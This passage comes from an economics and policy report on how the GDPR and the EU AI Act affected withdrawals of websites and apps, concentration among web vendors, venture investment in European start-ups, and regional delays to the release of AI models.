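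Fortune (2018) reported that Lee Enterprises, which owns dozens of American dailies, called European traffic to its local sites "de minimis" and said it had no plans to comply. Local American papers earn almost nothing from European readers, so V in the earlier calculation was close to zero and even a small F was too much.

But the size of a newspaper seems to have mattered less than who owned it. *Forbidden fruit or soured grapes?* (Thurman, Sly and colleagues, 2022) reports that every newspaper site owned by Lee, Tribune Publishing or New Media Investment Group blocked Europeans, while those owned by Gannett, McClatchy, Advance and Digital First Media did not. A chain can write one privacy policy for all its papers or block European readers from all of them, so a few executives decided for hundreds of papers.

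Nobody seems to have published a full count of the sites that came back, but some withdrawals were brief. Two British television channel sites owned by A&E Networks returned after about six days, according to Econsultancy, and the reading app Instapaper returned in August 2018. A year after the law took effect, the VPN review site Top10VPN found that 42% of American news sites were still blocking Europeans and another 9% offered them a limited service, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Over 40 per cent of US news sites are still blocked* (2019). South's count covered only the largest newspapers, so comparing the two does not show that blocking spread. The GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news, was still finding blocked American sites, including Penn State's student newspaper, two and a half years after the law took effect.

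Thurman and colleagues followed four larger titles that did return. For each, they compared the ratio of British to Canadian visitors before and after the restrictions. Because Canadians had full access throughout, the ratio filters out changes in a site's general popularity.

| Site | Restriction | Full access returned | Change in British audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Blocked | December 2018, after 7 months | −55% |
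| Us Weekly | Blocked | December 2019, after 18 months | −44% |
| Chicago Tribune | Blocked | April 2020, after about 23 months | −61% |
| USA Today | Stripped-down site | September 2020, after 28 months | −57% |

Part of the loss came from a general decline in British interest in American news. Over the period measured for the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and *Washington Post*, which never blocked Europeans, lost 28% and 29%, and the *New York Post* lost 11%. Thurman and colleagues estimate that the general decline explains between a fifth and about half of the *Los Angeles Times*'s loss and 28% to 75% of the *Chicago Tribune*'s.

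A publisher that left for even seven months lost a good part of its British audience for years afterwards, and a smaller audience gives a publisher less reason to return. The three newspapers that stayed did not visibly gain from their rivals' absence. Their British audiences also fell, by 6% to 24%, in the first six months of the restrictions, though they might have fallen further if their rivals had stayed.

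Some publishers that stayed open to Europeans changed little. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022) reports that news and media sites in both the United States and the EU tracked visitors less at first, but that the reduction had reversed several months later.

### Products left, but did firms?

An app can disappear without a firm closing. Developers in the German survey had published 5.8 apps on average, so many could withdraw one and keep the others, and 39% were hobbyists with no firm to close. Similarly, the *Omaha World-Herald* blocked European readers but continued publishing in Omaha.

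Researchers have documented the exit of products far better than the exit of firms. No study appears to have counted the companies that closed, or left Europe for good, because of the GDPR. Anyone can check whether an app or website is still available, but counting firm exits would be difficult because company registers rarely record why a business closed, and many of the smallest developers never registered a company. Studies of firms have mostly measured market shares, venture funding or profits instead. Chen and colleagues (2022), for example, found that compliance costs hurt the financial results of technology firms that targeted European consumers.

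The best evidence on whether foreign suppliers as a whole retreated from Europe comes from Apple's App Store, and it suggests that the strongest ones did not. *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* uses Apple's charts of top apps over 26 months between 2017 and 2019 to track where each country's successful apps came from. After the GDPR, apps from outside the EU took a larger share of the charts in EU countries.

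Exits do not seem to explain this shift. If foreign apps had gained because European developers left, the remaining European apps should have gained too, but they did not. European apps also did not lose ground outside the EU, as they would have if compliance had made them worse. The shift was larger for free apps than for paid ones, and strongest in categories that need a lot of personal data and in countries where people worry most about privacy. The researchers concluded that the law had made Europeans more willing to trust unfamiliar foreign apps.

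If they are right, the GDPR raised V for some foreign developers as well as F, and complying brought them customers they would not otherwise have had. But charts of top apps cover only successful apps, whose developers can usually afford to comply. The charts contain almost nothing about the small foreign developers who were most likely to give up on Europe.

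## Market concentration after the GDPR

Foreign apps as a group gained ground in Europe after the GDPR. Among the companies that supply websites with advertising and other technology, the largest American firms gained, Google most of all. Websites cut back on outside suppliers when the law took effect, mostly dropping smaller ones. By the end of 2018, market concentration had largely returned to its earlier level, except in advertising.

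These suppliers, usually called vendors, provide websites with adverts, visitor statistics, video players, fonts and sharing buttons. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts each vendor's servers directly. Researchers can therefore list a site's vendors by loading it, which makes these business relationships easier to observe than most.

### The concentration index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It runs from nearly 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 (100²) for a monopoly.

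Suppose four vendors have 40, 30, 20 and 10 of the 100 links between websites and vendors in a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Websites then cut 15 links, leaving the vendors with 38, 27, 15 and 5. Their shares of the remaining 85 links are 44.7%, 31.8%, 17.6% and 5.9%, and the index is about 3,350. It has risen by 12% although the largest vendor lost links too. If every vendor had lost the same percentage of its links, the index would not have changed. The index does not measure prices.

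Under the guidelines in force in 2018, American competition authorities considered a market highly concentrated if it scored above 2,500 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They used an increase of 100 points as a threshold for scrutinising mergers.

### What websites cut

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They loaded each homepage through a connection that made the visitor appear to be in France, once in the two days before GDPR enforcement began on 25 May 2018 and 13 more times by early December.

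The average site used 14.5 vendors before the GDPR deadline and 12.4 a week later, a fall of 15%. About three-quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline, so a cause other than the GDPR is unlikely. Over the same week, the concentration index for all vendors rose by 17%, from 146 to 171.

An index of 146 is very low because it treats makers of fonts and sellers of adverts as competitors. The working-paper version, *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), breaks the market into categories. The four largest contain 94% of the links that the economists could classify:

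| Category | Vendors per site before | Change after a week | HHI before | HHI after a week | HHI change by end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 4.39 | −24% | 348 | 436 | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1.78 | −10% | 1,892 | 1,936 | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 1.25 | −11% | 4,116 | 4,355 | −0.2% |
| Social media | 0.79 | −12% | 4,251 | 4,412 | −3.6% |

Advertising had the deepest cuts in vendor use and the largest percentage rise in concentration. Concentration rose by more points in audience measurement and social media, which were already highly concentrated. Advertising looks less concentrated than it is because a site can use many ad vendors at once. Google's ad platform had only 14.5% of the links between sites and ad vendors, but almost 63% of all sites used it.

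Concentration fell slightly among vendors of customer-service chat tools and of "native" adverts, which imitate a site's own articles, but these categories were tiny.

### Why the largest vendors gained

The GDPR treats cookies, the identifiers that vendors store in a visitor's browser, as personal data. A website that shares this data with a vendor can be jointly liable for what the vendor does with it, so every vendor adds some legal risk. A site can reduce the risk by using fewer vendors, but it must then decide which ones to keep.

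Johnson and colleagues looked at sites that had used both a category's leading vendor and a rival, then dropped one. In advertising, 98.9% of these sites kept Google. In audience measurement, 93.5% kept Google, and in social media, 87.2% kept Facebook. Across all categories, Google's share of links rose from 28.8% to 31.9% and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without these two companies, the concentration index would have fallen by 6%.

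Google and Facebook still lost customers. The share of sites using Google's ad platform fell from 62.8% to 57.2%, a relative drop of about 9%, while links to ad vendors as a whole fell by 24%. Facebook's share fell from 49.8% of sites to 45%. The economists did not observe prices or revenue, but they cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis suggesting that both companies' revenue grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market in 2018.

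The websites may have kept the better product, since a site that can have only one ad vendor will probably choose the one that brings in the most money. They may also have expected a large vendor to comply more reliably, or to draw regulators' attention away from them. Convenience does not explain the choice, because keeping Google or Facebook meant extra work in 2018, when neither had joined the industry's standard system for passing on visitors' consent.

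This concentration came through customers' choice of vendors, rather than through the fixed compliance costs that weigh most on small firms. A small vendor could therefore lose business even if it complied cheaply.

The concentration index rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data (12% excluding ad vendors) and by 6% among the rest. The GDPR was meant to reduce the collection of personal data, and at first it probably did, but the biggest collectors received a larger share of what remained.

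### Why consent requests were not the cause

Consent requests may also have contributed to market concentration, since Campbell and colleagues theorise that they favour large firms. A site that must name its vendors when it asks for consent has a reason to keep the ones people recognise.

To test this, Johnson and colleagues compared the 14% of sites that used a known tool for cookie notices or consent with the rest. The index rose by 25 points in both groups, from 126 to 151 with the tool and from 152 to 177 without it. Visitors also rarely saw the vendors' names. A separate study of 1,000 popular European sites in August 2018 found that none named its vendors on the first consent screen and few did on the second.

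The test covers only the websites' choice of vendors. A scan of homepages cannot detect whether readers avoided small websites, as Campbell and colleagues predicted. The scanning tool also never clicked on anything, so it recorded the vendors that loaded before a visitor had consented. Most sites loaded vendors before consent, although regulators said this was illegal.

### The rebound

By early December 2018, the average site was using as many vendors as before the GDPR, and the overall concentration index was within 1% of its old level. In advertising, sites still used 6.3% fewer vendors than before. The advertising index was 6.3% higher, at 367 compared with 345, so about a quarter of its initial rise remained. Regulators had criticised advertising more than any other category.

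The law may still have been reducing vendor use in December, even though use had returned to its old level. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the GDPR. If that growth had continued, the average site would have had about 15 vendors in December, slightly more than it did. The economists had no unaffected websites for comparison, and they trust their first-week estimates far more than their December ones.

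Sites might have added vendors back once they had a way to ask for consent, but this would explain only 1.4% of the rebound in vendors per site. The share of sites with a consent or cookie-notice tool rose by 4.9 percentage points after the first week, and adopting one was associated with about 0.55 extra vendors, which comes to 0.03 vendors per site. The ordinary growth of the industry could account for about a fifth of the rebound.

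By December, websites had restored only a third of the vendor links they cut in the first week. Most of the growth came from sites adding established vendors they had not used before, which suggests that the vendors had improved their services or the sites' needs had changed.

Weak enforcement is probably a large part of the remaining explanation, though it is harder to measure. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, when France's data protection authority fined Google 100 million euros and Amazon 35 million. An early draft, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, contains a model of how this would work. The GDPR's maximum fine of 4% of revenue acts as a tax, multiplied by α, the chance of a fine as the website sees it. The website's expected profit is

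(1 − φ − 0.04α)R − (payments to vendors),

where R is revenue, which rises with the use of vendors, and φ is the share of revenue that goes on the cost of goods sold. A higher α makes each vendor worth less to the site. The vendors with the highest costs, which have the smallest market shares, were barely worth paying for to begin with, so they lose their customers first and the market becomes more concentrated. When α falls again, small vendors return.

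The model correctly predicts the direction of both changes but cannot explain the size of the first. A publisher funded by advertising has almost no cost of goods, so φ is about 0. Even if a fine were certain, the publisher's return on vendors would fall by only 4%, and the model implies that it would drop at most about 4% of them. A shop with thin margins would drop more. Websites in May 2018 probably feared more than the fine, or overreacted to a law that nobody had yet seen enforced. The 2022 version omits the model and presents weak enforcement only as speculation.

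Later events support the view that concentration rises when firms expect enforcement. In autumn 2020 the advertising industry introduced a stricter version of its consent system, and in spring 2021 the French authority began to enforce its cookie rules. Johnson and colleagues found that vendor use fell and concentration rose around both dates. If expected enforcement does raise concentration, the 2018 rebound is a poor guide to the effects of a law that regulators enforce steadily.

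### Websites outside the law's reach

The GDPR also changed websites that it did not cover. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, 2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using a public archive that records the outside servers each homepage contacts. They sorted the sites by where the owner was based and whether the site had an audience in the EU, then estimated how much the number of outside domains contacted rose or fell in May 2018 relative to its earlier trend.

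| Owner based in | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row shows a small and brief Brussels effect. By November these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the law. Running a single version saves money, and Peukert and colleagues suggest that some owners also expected similar laws at home or wanted the option of serving Europeans later. Some sites may also be in the wrong row, because an English-language site with a few European customers could count as having no EU audience even though the law covered it.

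Even this small fall would distort a difference-in-differences estimate. Using these sites as the control group would reduce the law's estimated effect on European sites from 7.6% to 5.4%. Sites offering pirated content, which had little reason to care about data protection law, showed no significant change, so it is less likely that a technical change across the whole web caused the fall.

Peukert and colleagues also found that Google gained, but much less than in the other study. Google's share of all links rose about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. It gained 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, and lost share in video players and content delivery. The index rose 1.7%, from 951 to 967.

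The visitor's location explains the contrast with 17% better than the way the two groups count firms. The archive's servers are in California, so Peukert and colleagues saw the pages that Americans get, and most of their sites had no duty to comply. Their data come closer to showing how the law affected the rest of the world than how it affected Europe. Peukert and colleagues also treat Google as one firm, while Johnson and colleagues treat most of its products as separate vendors. But the shares that Johnson and colleagues report imply that their index would have risen by about a fifth if they had counted Google as one firm.

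Location may also explain why the two studies disagree about which sites reacted most, since a large site has the resources to show Europeans one version and Americans another. Johnson and colleagues, whose visits appeared to come from France, found the deepest cuts on popular sites, while Peukert and colleagues found that the thousand most popular sites changed little.

Foreign sites were sometimes more cautious than European ones. In Johnson and colleagues' data, sites with only a few European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors, and also cut more than sites with none. The economists suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, as it does under the AI Act. A site that earns 5% of its income in Europe risks as large a fine as one of the same size that earns all of it there, but gives up much less by being careful.

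### Firms' use of data and computing

Websites reversed many of their cuts within months, but firms in general kept reducing their use of data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider covering about 37,000 firms. It compares firms that used data centres only in Europe with firms in the same industry, and with similar earlier usage, that used them only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the American ones, relative to the gap before the law. A chart in NBER's summary of the study, *Firm Responses to the EU’s Data Privacy Requirements*, shows the gap widening steadily to about 35% after seven quarters.

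The GDPR restricts data rather than computing, but firms' computing fell too. Demirer and colleagues estimated that firms mostly cannot replace one with the other. A firm that stores fewer customer records has less to process, so it also needs fewer machines.

The economists used these choices to calculate how large a rise in the price of data would have made firms behave the same way. The average was 22%, with 28% for software firms and 15% for manufacturers. Larger firms faced smaller increases. Costs that grow with a firm's use of data can therefore also favour larger firms, which the simple comparison of fixed and variable costs leaves out.

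The effect on total costs was small. Storage accounts for only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing, so the combined cost rose by 3.9%. That spending is a small part of most firms' budgets, so production costs rose by about 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for services and 0.1% for manufacturers. The increase totals 18.1 billion euros a year across the EU firms in these industries. These figures exclude fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, and the study leaves out multinationals.

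Some of the missing data may have moved to other cloud providers or to firms' own servers, but such moves probably explain little of the fall. Demirer and colleagues found similar results among firms that used a single cloud provider and among start-ups, which rarely own servers.

### Findings that point the other way

*Economic research on privacy regulation*, a survey by Johnson (2023), who was also first author on the vendor study, concludes that most economists, but not all, have found that the GDPR harmed firms. Research on how networks connect to one another found no effect on the internet's basic infrastructure. Online publishers did not produce less content.

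One study of nearly 267,000 European and American firms found no statistically significant change in profit margins overall after the GDPR, but a fall of 1.9% in data-intensive sectors such as banking and communications. A British study found that in sectors where the data protection authority had pursued cases more often, 12% fewer firms entered the market and 13% more left, relative to other sectors.

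Some firms lost records but got better data on the users who remained. In one study, a company that targets offers at users of travel websites lost the records of people who refused consent. The remaining users had longer search histories, partly because privacy-minded users had previously cleared their cookies and shown up as several different people. The company lost revenue, but the remaining users may have been easier to predict.

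## Investment in young technology firms after the GDPR and the AI Act

After the GDPR took effect, investors made fewer deals with young European technology firms relative to similar American ones. Economists have measured this drop fairly well for the first year and a half. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for the AI Act, although lobbyists and investors often talk as if one exists.

Venture capital is money that funds put into young companies in return for shares. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. The journal's publisher, INFORMS, summarizes the main results in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The data came from the commercial databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert and covered January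 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals closed by European firms fell 26.1% relative to American firms. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar figure.

The youngest firms and those that handle the most data lost more deals. Deals fell by about 31% for firms that depend heavily on data and by 30.3% for firms up to three years old, while early-stage deals fell by 34%. Firms that sell to consumers lost more deals than firms that sell to businesses, and their deals began to fall soon after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, two years before it applied.

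In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) also reported 17.8% fewer first funding rounds in Europe, with declines of 22.7% for consumer firms and 12.4% for business suppliers.

### Foreign investors pulled back most

An American fund knows less than a French one about how the French regulator behaves, so a new European law should worry it more. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, using 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. They grouped the deals by where the lead investor, who usually puts in the most money and does most of the vetting, was based. They then compared each group of European deals with its counterpart in the United States. For example, they compared American-led deals in Europe with European-led deals in America.

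| European firms | Deals led by US investors | Deals led by EU investors |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20.6% | −13.0% |
| Data-related | −24.8% | −14.0% |
| Not data-related | −14.5% | −9.3% |
| Never funded before the GDPR's adoption | −23.4% | −14.1% |
| Raising more from an earlier lead investor | −16.1% | −9.3% |

"Data-related" is a rough label based on keywords such as "apps", "e-commerce" and "AI", so the sample includes some AI start-ups. The overall fall in European-led deals is only weakly statistically significant.

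The distance between European firms and their lead investors shrank by 14%. Some American funds stayed, and more of them joined deals led by a European investor, which let them rely on a local partner's knowledge of the law. The size of the increase in joint deals is unclear. The paper gives it as 37% in one place and 37 percentage points in another, but its regression coefficient allows a rise of at most about 8 percentage points.

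The estimates of how much was invested are less reliable than those of how many deals were made. In an early version of the work, foreign investors made 22.2% fewer deals and put 41.9% less into each, which together would cut their total investment by more than half. In the 2025 version, American-led deals fell by 20.6% and the money in them by only 13.2%, so the average deal would have grown. The often-quoted loss of $1.58 billion a year in American investment is based on a 10% fall that is only weakly significant. The Data Catalyst Institute supported two of the four economists.

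### Lost, moved or merely left behind

A 26% fall relative to the United States can come about in very different ways. Suppose investors make 100 deals a month in Europe and 200 in America before a law. All three of these outcomes give the same estimate:

| What happened | Deals in Europe | Deals in the US | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe lost deals outright | 100 → 74 | 200 → 200 | −26% |
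| Deals moved to America | 100 → 81 | 200 → 219 | −26% |
| America boomed and Europe stood still | 100 → 100 | 200 → 270 | −26% |

In the second case, Europe lost 19% of its deals, but worldwide start-up funding did not fall. In the third, the law may have had no effect, unless Europe would otherwise have shared in the boom.

A mixture of these seems to have happened. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), American investors' monthly deals in US firms rose from about 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the GDPR, while their deals in EU firms fell from about 80 to 50. Much of the widening gap therefore came from growth in US deals. Deals in the two regions had moved in parallel before 2016, but that does not rule out a later American boom.

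Europe faced other shocks in the same years, including Brexit. Bosio, Butticè and colleagues found in *How Brexit reshaped venture capitals market* that British venture hubs cut their EU investments immediately after the Brexit announcement in 2016. This timing fits the 2018 drop poorly, but the GDPR study counts Britain as part of the EU and cannot fully separate the effects of Brexit from those of the GDPR.

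One way round this is to compare industries as well as regions, so that any shock that affects all European start-ups equally cancels out. In the table above, American-led deals fell by 24.8% for data-related firms and 14.5% for the rest, so data-related deals fell by only about 12% relative to the others. Jin, Leccese and colleagues take this approach throughout the revised version of their paper (2025). They found that rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the European industries most exposed to the law, relative to less exposed industries. However, if a fund moved its money from a Berlin advertising start-up to a Berlin battery start-up, this method would count the move twice, as a fall in advertising and as a rise in the comparison group.

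The study also covers a short period. The American pullback reached 26% in the first ten months and had shrunk to about 15% by the end of 2019, when the data end. The pandemic then disrupted venture funding everywhere, and no later estimate seems to exist. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, nonetheless treats the early figure as permanent. It reports a 26% fall in the number of deals over eleven months as a 26% fall in investment "since the GDPR was enacted", and presents this alongside a cumulative funding gap of $1.21 trillion that starts in 2015, three years before the law applied.

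### American start-ups with European users

The GDPR also covers American firms that serve Europeans, which makes the comparison with America less clear. *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper by CNIL, the French data protection authority, points out the same problem with studies of the law in general.

In *Does EU-Consumer Privacy Harm Financing of US-App-Startups?*, Kircher and Förderer (2021) compared American app start-ups that the GDPR affected with American start-ups that it did not. The affected firms raised less venture capital and were more likely to close. This is a short conference paper, so its evidence is limited, but it comes closest to measuring whether an extraterritorial rule reduced investment in firms on another continent. Its results also imply that comparisons between Europe and America understate the damage in Europe, because the GDPR hurt some American firms too. Capital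 that moved to America makes the same comparisons overstate the damage, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

Relocating does not help a start-up much because the rules apply to any firm that serves European customers. A Berlin company that moves to Boston must still comply unless it gives up its German customers. An investor who wants to avoid the law therefore looks for firms that were never going to sell in Europe, and those are mostly American. Jia and colleagues described this in 2021 as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each country has a reason to keep its data rules lax and attract capital even if all would be better off with strict ones. Applying the rules by customer location weakens that incentive but does not remove it.

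### What investors said about the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The most quoted evidence of its effect on funding is the *AI Act Impact Survey*, which examined the draft law. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, carried out the survey, and Hub France IA, a French AI association, published the report in December 2022. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the survey covered just over 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms in the EU. At least a third of the start-ups' systems looked likely to count as high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed 5% to 15%.

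The survey's most widely repeated results came from 15 investors. Eleven of them (73%) expected the AI Act to make European start-ups less competitive, and nine were turning toward low-risk AI. The newsletter The AI Man was still repeating these figures long afterwards. Among the start-ups, 16% were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU, but there seems to be no count of how many did. The organisers were also campaigning for changes to the draft Act, and firms that expected it to hurt them had more reason to respond.

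TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a February 2026 poll by ACT, a trade association for app developers, in which 58% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays because of regulation. They put the average annual loss at between €94,000 and €322,000 per firm. These figures cannot isolate the effect of the AI Act, because they cover all regulation and combine EU developers with British ones, whom the Act binds only through their European sales.

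Vestbee, a platform for start-ups and investors, reported that over thirty founders and investors signed an open letter against the AI Act in mid-2025. Even ICLE, a law and economics centre that has criticised the EU's digital rules at length, says the evidence that the newest of these rules harm start-ups is "anecdotal".

### Studies of the Act itself

Researchers have started to look for effects of the AI Act, mostly in patents and product approvals. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined AI in healthcare over six years, before and after the Act was announced. It found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals of AI devices or new patent filings. For venture funding, it compared only average levels in EU and non-EU countries. The averages differed, but this comparison gives little evidence about the cause.

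Tomić and Dragičević (2026) analyzed 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper. They found no absolute decline in patenting after the GDPR, the European Green Deal or the AI Act, and the EU outperformed the United States in AI patents. The EU fell behind other countries in the number of privacy patents, but its number of high-quality privacy patents rose. The patent records also suggest a net flow of AI talent from the US to the EU, the opposite of the brain drain that critics of the Act describe. Tomić and Dragičević estimate that regulation explains about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the US.

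These results count against the claim that the Act has crushed European AI research, but they are weak evidence about start-ups. Large companies file many of the patents, and an application can follow years of work funded before the law existed. Patenting has not fallen in absolute terms, but AI is growing so fast that a law could slow growth considerably without reversing it. The EU also paired the Act with subsidies, including a €43 billion programme for chips, so the patent figures reflect the effects of both.

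No credible causal estimate exists of the AI Act's effect on venture funding. Comparing EU and US funding before and after April 2021 would not isolate that effect, because ChatGPT came out nineteen months later and set off an investment boom centred on a few American companies.

### What the funding gap can tell us

The AI boom has made the investment gap between Europe and America very large. AI accounted for almost half of all venture funding worldwide, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). Balderton, a London venture capital firm, puts private AI investment in the US at nearly eight times the EU's. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the US and $4.5 billion in the UK.

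Relative to the size of its economy, the UK attracted only about a third as much private AI investment as the United States. The AI Act is hard to blame for this gap, because the UK left the EU before the Commission proposed the Act, and it does not apply to British start-ups that sell only in the UK.

The gap between the EU and the US is also older than the AI Act. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the US, and since 2013 the US has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, compared with the EU's 11. American start-ups can sell to one large market in one language, and cheaper electricity lowers the cost of running the data centres that AI needs. Each of these differences would leave Europe behind even without an AI law.

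Totals can also mislead because a few American financings can move the ratio between continents. Mega-deals, the very largest rounds, made up about 73% of global AI investment value, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). The same paper found that IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% when counting just the 27 EU members. AI venture funding in those 27 countries has not climbed back above its 2021 level. That year was the peak of a worldwide venture boom fed by very low interest rates, so the lower funding since then is not clear evidence that the Commission's AI Act proposal, also made in 2021, reduced investment.

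### A study that could answer the question

A convincing study would compare start-ups that differ mainly in their exposure to the Act. Researchers could sort AI firms by what they were building before the Act was proposed in April 2021. Software for hiring or credit scoring falls in the high-risk category, while a tool that writes video-game dialogue generally does not. Researchers could then compare investment in the two kinds of firm, inside and outside the EU, before and after the proposal. A general rise in investment in American AI would cancel out, provided it favoured both kinds of firm equally.

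The study would also need to include American and British start-ups with European customers, to see whether the rule's effects depend in practice on where a firm's customers are, as Kircher and Förderer found for the GDPR. Counting deals worldwide would show whether funding had disappeared or moved elsewhere. Company registers could show which founders moved their headquarters, whereas surveys have only asked whether they intend to.

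The postponement of the high-risk rules, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which became law in July 2026, provides a second test. If fear of those rules was holding back investment, funding for European hiring and credit software should have risen relative to other European AI, beginning around the time of the proposal. A delay is a weaker change than a repeal, since an investor who expects to hold shares for seven years still has to plan for the rules to take effect in December 2027. But an effect that appeared with the law and shrank with its postponement would be much harder to attribute to American capital markets or energy prices.

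None of this would work for the companies that train the largest models, because there are only a few dozen of them and a single funding round can exceed everything that hundreds of start-ups raise in a year. For them, the evidence has to come from decisions about particular models.

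## AI models delayed, withheld or kept in-house

The largest record of such decisions is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares their availability in the United States, the EU and the UK. About one release in nine reached the EU late or not at all.

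| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases that came late or never arrived | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases that came late or never arrived | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for a model that ranked as the most capable at the time | 71 days, for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app | none |

The last row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking of models by the research group Epoch AI. Claude 3 Opus led that ranking in spring 2024, while Europeans were still waiting for the web app. Anthropic opened its programming interface to European and American developers on the same day, so the delay affected people who wanted to chat with the model much more than companies that wanted to build products with it.

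### What held the releases back

GovAI's researchers looked in public sources for the most likely reason for each late or missing release. They attributed a case to regulation if that seemed to be the main cause, even if other causes contributed, and they call these judgements tentative. They attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation and nine to other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that was not ready. The remaining three fall into neither group.

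The 68 cases appear to cover the EU and the UK together. Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41, and 7% is about 26. These add up to roughly 68 only if models that missed both markets are counted twice. If regulation explains the same share of cases in each market, it was the main reason about 9% of releases reached the EU late or not at all.

Data protection law caused most of the regulatory cases, and the most common question was whether a company may train a model on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text-only models, probably because a photograph or a recorded voice can identify a person more readily than most sentences can.

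Britain kept the GDPR's rules almost unchanged when it left the EU, so the wording of the law cannot explain why companies skipped the UK less often than the EU. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how data protection rules apply to language models. The earlier calculation leads to a similar answer. Compliance should cost about the same in both places, and the UK is the smaller market, so companies should have been more willing to skip it. They skipped it less often, probably because they saw a lower chance of a penalty there or had a clearer idea of what compliance meant.

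GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. The Act had little opportunity to do so, because its duties on model providers applied for only the last ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Still, delays did not rise when the duties began, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies withheld a publicly released model from the EU or the UK. This suggests that the documentation and copyright duties alone were not enough to make these companies postpone a launch.

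Delays had been falling for some time before that. GovAI suggests two compatible explanations. The companies turned from research groups into businesses with compliance departments and a reason to sell everywhere, and regulators gradually explained how data protection law applies to chatbots.

### How far the figures go

The study covers four of the richest AI developers. Unlike most of the news sites and app developers that withdrew after the GDPR, they can easily pay for compliance and have a lot to lose in Europe. The study's 375 releases include none from Chinese laboratories or from start-ups that never opened their products to Europeans, so the rate for all developers could be well above 11%.

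The causes come from public sources, and companies choose what to disclose. A company that wants the EU to loosen a law benefits from blaming that law for a delay, while a company short of chips has little reason to say so. This probably inflates the share of the 68 cases attributed to regulation. But a company that fears an investigation may cite "product readiness" instead of legal concerns.

Measuring delay relative to the United States also misses effects common to both markets. If a developer postponed a launch worldwide to finish its European paperwork, or trained a weaker model everywhere to avoid a copyright dispute, the gap between the two markets would be zero, so the figures would not capture any Brussels effect. A simple count also gives a minor variant of a model the same weight as a company's flagship.

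John Lidiard, a co-author of the study covered in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, told Markeviciute (2026) that policymakers should weigh delayed access when they design and apply AI rules. Markeviciute adds that the European Parliament was considering changes that would make data rules easier for AI developers, but the EU was also reviewing copyright law, which could make releases harder again.

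### ChatGPT in Italy and Llama in the EU

In the best-known case, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 31 March 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy, arguing that the company had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off for Italian users and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form for people to object to the use of their data. *ChatGPT in the Age of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, described GDPR compliance as a major issue for OpenAI at the time and still uncertain in some countries.

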